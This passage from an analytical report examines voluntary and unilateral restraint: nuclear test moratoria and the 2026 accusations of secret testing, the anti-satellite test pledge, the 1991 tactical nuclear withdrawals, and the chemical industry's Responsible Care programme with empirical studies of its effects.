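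Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, argues that signatories still have a legal duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose. This duty gives the current halt a somewhat stronger legal basis than the earlier ones had. It is a weak constraint, however, because a signatory can escape it by making clear that it does not intend to join.

Simulation has made the moratorium much easier to keep. The United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, now maintains its warheads with computer models, laser facilities and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The programme costs about $25 billion a year. Every year since 1996, the secretaries of energy and defence have certified that the country does not need to resume explosive testing. Russia has comparable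 methods.

A general return to testing could harm the United States and Russia, the two countries that have tested most, because others would gain data that these two already have. Rusten thinks China would gain more than either, though it is very unlikely to test first. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) also expected other countries to follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to continue the halt as well as a cooperative one. The situation looks more like the assurance game described earlier than it did in 1985, because the reward for racing while others hold back has fallen.

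Good detection also helps sustain the moratoria. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so it would very probably detect a secret test of a full-sized warhead.

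The third halt could begin because the United States and the Soviet Union were both finishing their modernisation programmes by 1991, so neither had to give up much more than the other. The Cold War was also ending, which makes it hard to say how much of the change came from the weapons programmes and how much from better relations. The nuclear powers have since begun modernising again, and some are enlarging their arsenals, yet none has openly returned to explosive tests. Equal stages of development therefore cannot fully explain why the halt has lasted, and simulation probably explains more of it.

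### Accusations and preparations, 2019–26

The current halt is weakest on very small explosions, because each country made its own promise and no common text defines what the promises cover. The United States, Britain and France observe a *zero-yield* standard, which forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Rusten says that the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shared this understanding, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Since 2019 the U.S. government has accused Russia of failing to meet the zero-yield standard.

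In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive treaty to match the status of the United States, and promised not to test unless the United States did. At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary said within days that this did not mean nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium but would test if the United States did. China said it was keeping its own moratorium. In the same month the United States voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty. It was the only country to oppose the resolution, which 168 countries backed.

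In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, alleged that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used *decoupling*, in which a bomb goes off inside a large underground chamber that muffles the shock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nor test site, and that the signal was not consistent with mining or an earthquake. China called the charges "outright lies".

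The monitoring organisation had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. According to Rusten, they occurred more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. Both were far below 500 tonnes, so the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence. The available data neither prove the American charge nor rule it out. The treaty provides for inspections that might have helped, but only after it enters into force, and the United States and the country it accused are both among those delaying that.

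Yeaw also said that the United States was ready to match such tests with low-yield explosions of its own, but he ruled out a return to enormous blasts in the atmosphere, according to AFP's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026). In August he said that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, Salem reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). Moscow replied in September that it would have to respond to these preparations, the Russian state broadcaster reported in *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026).

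Russia and the United States now both say they will refrain from testing only as long as others do. This condition can deter open testing, but it is dangerous when nobody can prove or disprove an accusation of secret testing. Russia has promised to respond if the United States tests, so a US test in response to a Chinese test that may not have happened could cause the moratorium to collapse even if no country had cheated first.

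Some recent steps may reduce that danger. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the test imitated the method China allegedly used. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits in October. About 250 experts also practised on-site inspections in Namibia. Robert Floyd, the head of the monitoring organisation, nevertheless told Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that he was alarmed to see states entertain a return to testing.

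As of early December 2026, no country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017. The allegations against China and Russia remain unproven, and the United States has announced preparations but no explosive test.

### The pledge not to destroy satellites

In 2022 the United States applied the same approach to space by promising not to destructively test direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles rise from the Earth and smash satellites into debris that can endanger other spacecraft. No law prohibited such tests. The pledge covers only destructive testing, so the United States may still develop and keep the missiles.

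More than 30 other governments have made the same commitment, including Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites with such missiles, have not. Most of the governments that joined had no such weapon to test, so their number is a poor measure of how much testing the pledge has prevented. The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and already knew that it could. China had done so in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021, so their refusal is harder to explain by an unequal need for further tests than Reagan's was.

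The pledge is easier to check than a ban on very small nuclear explosions, because countries that track objects in orbit can see the debris. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 2022, and 54 companies in 17 countries have since supported it. In 2025 Italy proposed that governments consider making the pledge legally binding. Sarah Erickson describes the proposal in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study and notes that the major space powers have not yet reciprocated. A treaty would make the American pledge a legal obligation, but it would not bind Russia, China or India unless they joined.

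## The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of *tactical nuclear weapons*, meant for use on or near a battlefield. They included artillery shells, land mines, depth bombs and warheads for short-range missiles. No treaty limited them. The START treaty, signed that July after almost a decade of work, covered only *strategic* weapons, which were long-range weapons that could reach the other country's homeland. Between September 1991 and January 1992, three presidents promised in four speeches to withdraw most of their tactical weapons and destroy many of them. Unlike Gorbachev's test halt of 1985, these promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, drew a matching response within days.

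### Four speeches

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. American ships and attack submarines would no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons under normal circumstances, and some of those weapons would go into storage. Bush kept the air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe. NATO had planned to negotiate with Moscow over artillery shells, but Bush said in his address (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991) that talks "would only perpetuate these systems". He asked the Soviet Union to match these steps but was ready to act even if it did not.

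A team of American officials flew to Moscow to argue for a favourable reply. They arrived at midday on 5 October, and the Foreign Ministry handed the team's leader the speech that Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch (2018) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the speech went further than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

| Speech | Promised whatever the reply | Offered only for matching or agreement |
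|---|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Destroy ground-launched tactical weapons; withdraw naval ones; take strategic bombers off alert | A treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads; joint work on warhead security |
| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads; store naval and air-defence warheads and destroy some; take 503 long-range missiles off alert | Store the air force's tactical weapons; destroy all naval tactical weapons |
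| Bush, 28 January 1992 | Stop producing the Peacekeeper missile; build only 20 B-2 bombers | Cut submarine warheads by about a third if Russia gave up land-based missiles with several warheads |
| Boris Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Destroy half of Russia's air-defence warheads, a third of its naval tactical weapons and half of its air-launched ones | Destroy long-range nuclear cruise missiles carried at sea; end combat patrols by missile submarines |

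Koch suspects that Gorbachev expected Washington to reject his conditional offers. His offer to store the air force's weapons, for example, would have required the United States to remove its bombs from Europe. Some of his unconditional promises required nothing new of him, since Soviet bombers were not routinely on alert. Both presidents mostly reserved their unconditional promises for things they were willing to do anyway.

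Corin estimates in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The figure is uncertain mainly because nobody outside Moscow knows how many the Soviet Union had. Estimates that Corin cites put the American tactical arsenal at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet arsenal was between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991, and Russia had 3,590 in 2001. These numbers imply a combined cut of between 16,900 and 23,600. The entire American stockpile, including strategic weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

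### Why both governments were willing

In August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but while it lasted US officials were unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also seemed likely to break up, leaving nuclear weapons in several new countries. Tactical weapons were the greatest worry because they were small, portable and widely scattered. In early September Bush told his advisers to prepare new proposals, and he announced them three weeks later.

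The danger was probably smaller than Washington feared, because the Soviet military had already moved tactical weapons out of most of the republics. But it was real, since a nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize nuclear weapons, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Bush's offer may also have helped Moscow collect the remaining weapons. Koch suggests that the other republics would more readily hand over weapons that Moscow had promised to destroy than weapons that would enlarge Russia's arsenal.

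Tactical weapons had also lost much of their military value. A study for General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and trouble-prone, and because accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Joint Chiefs, who had defended biological weapons in 1969, prepared a package that would have eliminated every naval tactical weapon, but civilian officials in the Defense Department insisted on keeping some in storage.

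Both governments were short of money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or $263 million. Bush faced a $200 billion budget deficit, although he warned that some of his steps might cost money at first. He gave up little by cancelling two mobile missiles and a new missile for bombers, because the Senate had voted against funding all three earlier that month.

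Russia had brought home all its tactical weapons from other countries by the spring of 1992, and by July the United States had removed all of its own from South Korea and all but its aircraft bombs from Europe. Sceptics conclude that the weapons would have gone anyway. Corin quotes Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, as saying in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled its share as obsolete. That may well be true of many of the weapons, but it doesn't explain the speed of the withdrawal. A delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal, because some of the weapons might have ended up in the hands of a new state or an armed group.

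### Osgood's plan for reducing tension

The exchange resembles a plan that the American psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1962 in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He wanted to show how one of two hostile states could begin to reverse an arms race without waiting for a treaty or disarming itself, and he called his method *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT.

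1. One state announces that it intends to reduce tension, so that its rival will see later steps as part of a plan.
2. It announces a specific step in advance and invites the rival to respond, without making a response a condition.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way that the rival can observe.
4. It keeps enough force to retaliate, and starts with steps small enough that it can survive being wrong about the rival.
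5. If the rival reciprocates, it takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival does nothing, it continues for a time with further small steps.
6. If the rival takes advantage, it responds just firmly enough to restore the earlier balance, and leaves the offer open.

Osgood's method can build the confidence that each side in an assurance game needs before it will restrain itself, because each kept promise gives the other side more reason to expect restraint. That confidence is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not restraining itself even when it expects restraint from the other.

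Bush followed much of the plan. He announced specific steps, invited a response, acted without waiting for one, and kept a large strategic arsenal. Gorbachev responded, and Bush and Yeltsin then exchanged a second round of steps. But the process was hardly graduated, since Bush opened with what he called the most fundamental change in nuclear forces in over 40 years. Neither side could easily observe what the other did with warheads in storage. The second round led the two sides back to a formal treaty, START II, which never took effect.

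Above all, Osgood designed his method for enemies. By September 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the superpowers had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Bush had known Gorbachev for six years. Gorbachev's test halt was closer to Osgood's conditions because it was a limited step taken amid deep distrust, but the United States kept testing. The events of 1991 show that reciprocal steps can work very fast between governments that already have some trust in each other, but they are much weaker evidence that such steps can create trust.

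### Comparing 1969, 1985 and 1991

In August 2026 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Bidgood and Revill's comparison of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, Gorbachev's test halt and the 1991 initiatives. For a government that wants a rival to reciprocate, they recommend acting when both are at similar stages of military modernisation and choosing steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They also recommend telling the rival privately before making a public announcement, to build trust. They find that reciprocation often comes late or in an unexpected form.

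The advice on modernisation has the most support, because the two nuclear build-ups were at different stages in 1985 and largely complete by 1991. But Bidgood and Revill write in their account of 1991 that the influence of weapons development on the initiatives "remains unclear".

Private notice explains less than it seems to, because Reagan had a day's notice of the Soviet test halt, while Gorbachev learned of Bush's initiative only hours before the speech. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him, which may have helped, but the two men also had a much better relationship than Reagan and Gorbachev had at the time of the test halt.

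The advice to make gestures that require sacrifice also fits the history poorly. Nixon and Bush both gave up weapons that their advisers considered of little use, and giving up so little helped them to act alone. Destroying a warhead is hard to undo even if the warhead has little use, and this may be what made Bush's offer credible.

Three cases are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. In 1991 the two governments had finished their build-ups, trusted each other more, needed money and feared the same disaster. Most of those conditions were missing in 1985, and any one of them might account for the difference. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three American and Soviet examples support hypotheses rather than general conclusions. All three are also well-known initiatives by superpowers, and a study that included forgotten offers might find that rivals usually ignore such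 offers.

### Promises that nobody could check

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) notes that informal promises are quicker to make and easier to reverse than treaties. The 1991 initiatives included no inspections. The two governments at first exchanged detailed progress reports, but the Russian reports became less and less informative and the exchange eventually ended. In 1997, Russia and NATO began sharing the percentages by which they had reduced their weapons, but they stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

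The American and Russian governments had not agreed on what "central storage" meant. American officials took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons. Russia took it to mean any site run by its defence ministry's nuclear directorate, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the directorate's head, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia no longer deployed tactical weapons at sea but could do so again if necessary.

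The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years later than planned. In 2004 Russia said that it had eliminated 75 percent of the Soviet tactical arsenal and had almost fulfilled its pledges. About six months later it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the pledges, which it called a gesture of goodwill. In 2007 Verkhovtsev said that Russia had finished destroying its ground-launched warheads, and that its 75 percent cut exceeded the 64 percent it had promised. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry called the initiatives "fully relevant."

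Nobody can verify the 75 percent reduction, because Russia never published the starting number. A cut of that size would have left 3,750 tactical weapons if the Soviet Union had 15,000, or more than 5,400 if it had 21,700. Sokov and Potter nevertheless think Russia probably completed its cuts two or three years after disowning the obligation. If they are right, Russia kept destroying the weapons because it no longer wanted them, and its promise to Washington no longer made much difference.

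Gorbachev had proposed turning the promises into a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved soon afterwards. When the U.S. Senate approved the New START treaty on strategic weapons in 2010, it required the president to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons. There is still no legally binding limit on them.

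### Declared limits after the treaties

Russia has since used unilateral declarations to preserve parts of treaties that were ending. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In February 2019, the day after the United States announced its withdrawal, Russia said that it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of violating the treaty, so it had little reason to trust this promise. Russia offered mutual inspections in 2020. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022, and meanwhile developed and tested missiles of its own.

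Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025 and stationed its Oreshnik intermediate-range missile in Belarus that December. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, because Russia deployed no such missiles on a meaningful scale while it lasted. He concedes that Russia may have been unable to build them in large numbers. Inspections might have established whether Russia was observing the moratorium, but not whether it had missiles it could have deployed.

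The New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its ceilings for another year. According to Kommersant, Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. When the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Stefanovich wrote in March that both countries still seemed to be observing the ceilings informally.

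That six-month period ended in August without a replacement, and Kommersant's source said that the two governments were holding no dialogue on one. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that Putin's proposal had come to nothing (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Neither country has publicly renounced the old ceilings the way Russia renounced its missile moratorium, but it is uncertain whether both remain below 1,550 because neither is obliged to let the other count its warheads.

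China complicates any return to the method of 1991. Bush and Gorbachev each had to consider only one comparable arsenal, but some in Washington now want to reconsider the old limits because China is expanding its forces. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reported in mid-November that China was resisting President Donald Trump's push for a three-way treaty, citing its smaller arsenal. Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen days later that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. As of early December, they have not agreed on any limit.

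## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies learned in the 1980s that the public would hold them responsible for one another's accidents. On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that this was "not a Carbide issue" but an industry issue. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that another company's accident would hurt even a company with the best record in the world. Insurers became wary even of chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

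The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

Investors reacted in much the same way. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent in the five years after Bhopal. Over the whole period, an accident lowered the share price of the company that had it by about 1 percent on average.

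### What the codes required

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association conceived Responsible Care in 1984 and introduced it to its members in 1986, according to a 2006 article in the magazine Quality Digest by Debra Phillips, who managed the American version of the programme. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in October 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its members ratified the programme a year later. Participation was voluntary because no law required companies to join the association, but a company that wanted the association's lobbying had to accept the programme and its codes.

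The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale. Members had to work with local officials on emergency plans and check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers. They did not have to give up any product, unlike the makers of ozone-destroying CFCs, who eventually had to stop making them.

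The association itself calculated that 87 percent of the programme went beyond American regulation in 1988, but only 25 percent did in 2002. Regulation had become stricter in the meantime. In 1992, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, introduced a standard for preventing chemical accidents.

The codes prescribed procedures and left each company to choose its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

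### A velvet glove

For more than a decade, the association relied mainly on its members' annual assessments of their own progress, each signed by the company's chief executive. Executives from leading companies pressed their slower counterparts at regional meetings. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American antitrust law limited the association's choices by restricting how far competitors may punish one another.

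Outsiders could learn little about what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996, and more than 60 percent of members eventually took part, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

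The American nuclear power industry had a stronger system. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. According to research King and Lenox cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. They also note that it dealt with fewer companies, which competed less, so the threat of a shutdown was not its only advantage.

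In 2002 the chemical association's board voted to make outside certification compulsory. Members had to start the process in 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007, and renew their certificates every three years. Auditors examined management systems at headquarters and individual plants. Companies also had to report performance data, which the association published on its website.

Phillips describes an intense debate over the change. Opponents said that it would be costly during a downturn, that it would replace ethics with paperwork, and that nobody had shown that such systems improved performance. Supporters pointed out that progress had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were demanding independent oversight. The American association was the first of 52 national associations in the programme to require certification.

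### Members' emissions

Researchers can compare members with non-members because, since 1987, American law has required plants to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the register's records for 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

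In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branches. They also tended to be larger, better known and in dirtier branches. In the following years, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branches. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test had little power because it relied on the few companies that joined or left. The result is some reason to doubt that membership slowed progress, but it is not evidence that membership helped.

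A voluntary scheme suffers from *adverse selection* when poor performers are especially likely to join, because they have the most to gain from its reputation. Membership gives such a company the evidence of due diligence described earlier, at little risk if nobody checks its performance. King and Lenox's results fit this account, though not perfectly, because most of the members in 1990 had probably belonged to the association before the programme existed and so cannot have joined to benefit from its reputation. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than comparable non-members.

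Adverse selection also makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are the ones that join, membership will look harmful even if it does nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution associated with that pressure should therefore come from membership. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used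 other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began.

One study found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. Companies may have made less effort because membership relieved them of outside pressure.

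The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. The plausible range ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The method also fails if a company that cleans up one plant can cheaply use the same technology at its others. There is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not greatly reduce pollution than that it increased pollution.

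Emissions data also miss much of what the codes covered, including emergency planning, transport and the safe use of products. Companies report their own figures, so if members reported more carefully than other companies, they would look dirtier than they were. The register does not record a plant's output, so researchers have to estimate it from the number of employees. A comparison with non-members also cannot detect benefits that reached the whole industry. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed to this by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

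### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They followed 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to OSHA. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. With a simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

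The larger estimate again depends on an instrumental variable, the proportion of a company's released pollutants that the law already required it to control. Companies with a high proportion were more likely to join because the programme's pollution code cost them little extra. Equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant should not directly affect accidents inside it.

There is good reason to doubt the estimated 69 percent reduction. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate assumes that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. The corresponding figure for only those accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches related to the codes is 6.70. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the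 narrower group cannot contain more accidents than the total. The main results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The matching estimate is easier to believe. It implies that membership prevented a little under a third of members' accidents, though matching cannot account for unmeasured differences.

A programme could nevertheless reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents and cutting pollution have different costs and benefits. Closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Fewer accidents also reduce insurance costs and liability. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and a company may earn nothing from reducing a legal release. Responsible Care asked members to do both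 but didn't enforce either, so one would expect them to do more of whatever was already in their interest.

### After certification became compulsory

If weak policing was the programme's main fault, members should have improved once outside audits began in 2005. Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 compared the change at members' plants after that date with the change at other plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

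Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, so even a study of this size may be too small to detect a modest improvement. More importantly, the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing pollution and safety. A company can have a sound system with unambitious targets, and verifying that it keeps its commitments does not make up for weak ones.

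The earlier gains in safety may not have lasted either. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues used a method similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to study the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly at the start, or that the rest of the industry caught up. They also had to guess which companies were members from 2002 to 2004, because the association refused repeated requests for a list.

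### What members gained

Responsible Care seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King found that before the programme, an average accident reduced other companies' share prices by 1.1 percent, and that this loss became negligible once the programme began. The improvement was concentrated in accidents at members' plants. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the industry association had reduced other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere, and afterwards this difference disappeared. If memories of Bhopal had simply faded, accidents at members and non-members should both have become less damaging. Barnett and King think that members reassured the public through plant tours, local meetings and quick, open responses to accidents. However, their models explain only 1 to 2 percent of the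 variation in share prices.

Members' share prices were no better protected than those of non-members when another company had an accident, so a company could free-ride by staying out. Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals had the most to lose from a bad reputation, which helps explain why they joined anyway. Joining may also have brought a benefit that non-members did not share. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones.

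The industry defended its codes on broader grounds. Phillips argued that certified companies had become better organised and improved their control over suppliers. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's criticism, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council replied that the association had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. He also noted that the programme had been recognised at that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. Supporters of self-regulation add that companies know their own processes better than regulators do. The commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill accepted this argument and recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a similar programme.

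Expertise is a good reason to let engineers write the codes, but a weaker reason to let companies judge their own compliance, since they also know best how to hide a failure.

### Acting before the law does

An industry may also write its own rules to prevent or weaken a law, which is called *pre-emption by self-regulation*. Maxwell and colleagues model this in three stages. First, companies choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Second, the public sees their choice and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law. If it does, the companies lobby against the law, and the outcome depends on how much each side spends. Third, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

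Companies can prevent a law by offering smaller cuts than it would require, because lobbying for the law is costly to the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would bring cuts worth 10 to the public, but organising and lobbying for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. Companies can then keep people from lobbying by offering cuts worth between 6 and 10, and they save their own lobbying costs as well.

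This doesn't necessarily leave the public worse off. In the model, voluntary cuts are permanent, so any law would add to them. Suppose that with the voluntary cuts in place, lobbying would bring the total value of cuts to 11. Lobbying costs 4, which would leave the public with 7, so the companies must offer cuts worth at least 7 to prevent it. The public then ends up with 7 instead of 6. The cuts are weaker than a law would have brought, but the public avoids the cost of lobbying.

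The threat of law therefore produces voluntary action only within a certain range. If organising for a law takes the public more effort than the law is worth, companies do nothing. As organising becomes easier, companies have to offer more to prevent the law. If it becomes very easy, they may have to offer so much that they prefer to fight the law. Each company would also like to free ride, leaving the others to make the cuts that keep the law away. Maxwell and colleagues therefore think that antitrust law should let competitors coordinate on reducing pollution, which a trade association can help them do.

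The public loses if self-regulation weakens its ability to threaten a law. Suppose a voluntary programme gives the companies such good arguments against regulation that lobbying would now bring the public a total benefit of only 8. After costs of 4, the public would gain 4, so an offer worth 4 is enough to stop it from lobbying. It then gets 4 instead of the 6 it would have had if the companies had done nothing and it had lobbied for a law.

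The model also assumes that voluntary cuts are real, visible and hard to reverse, as when a company builds them into its plant. Responsible Care fits this assumption badly, because its members promised to follow procedures and graded themselves. If the public gives up a law in return for cuts that never happen, it loses all the benefit the law would have brought.

### The 33/50 programme

The American government's *33/50 programme* had numerical targets, which Responsible Care lacked. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency offered favourable publicity and some technical help. It did not penalise companies that refused or fell short, but it might later regulate the same chemicals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) observe that the "stick"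 for Responsible Care was instead a disaster.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the public register fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal regulation was coming. To test whether such threats matter, they compared American states from 1987 to 1992, using membership of two environmental groups as a measure of how easily the public could organise. They allowed for the possibility that pollution affected membership. States with more members per head had lower releases of the 17 chemicals per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

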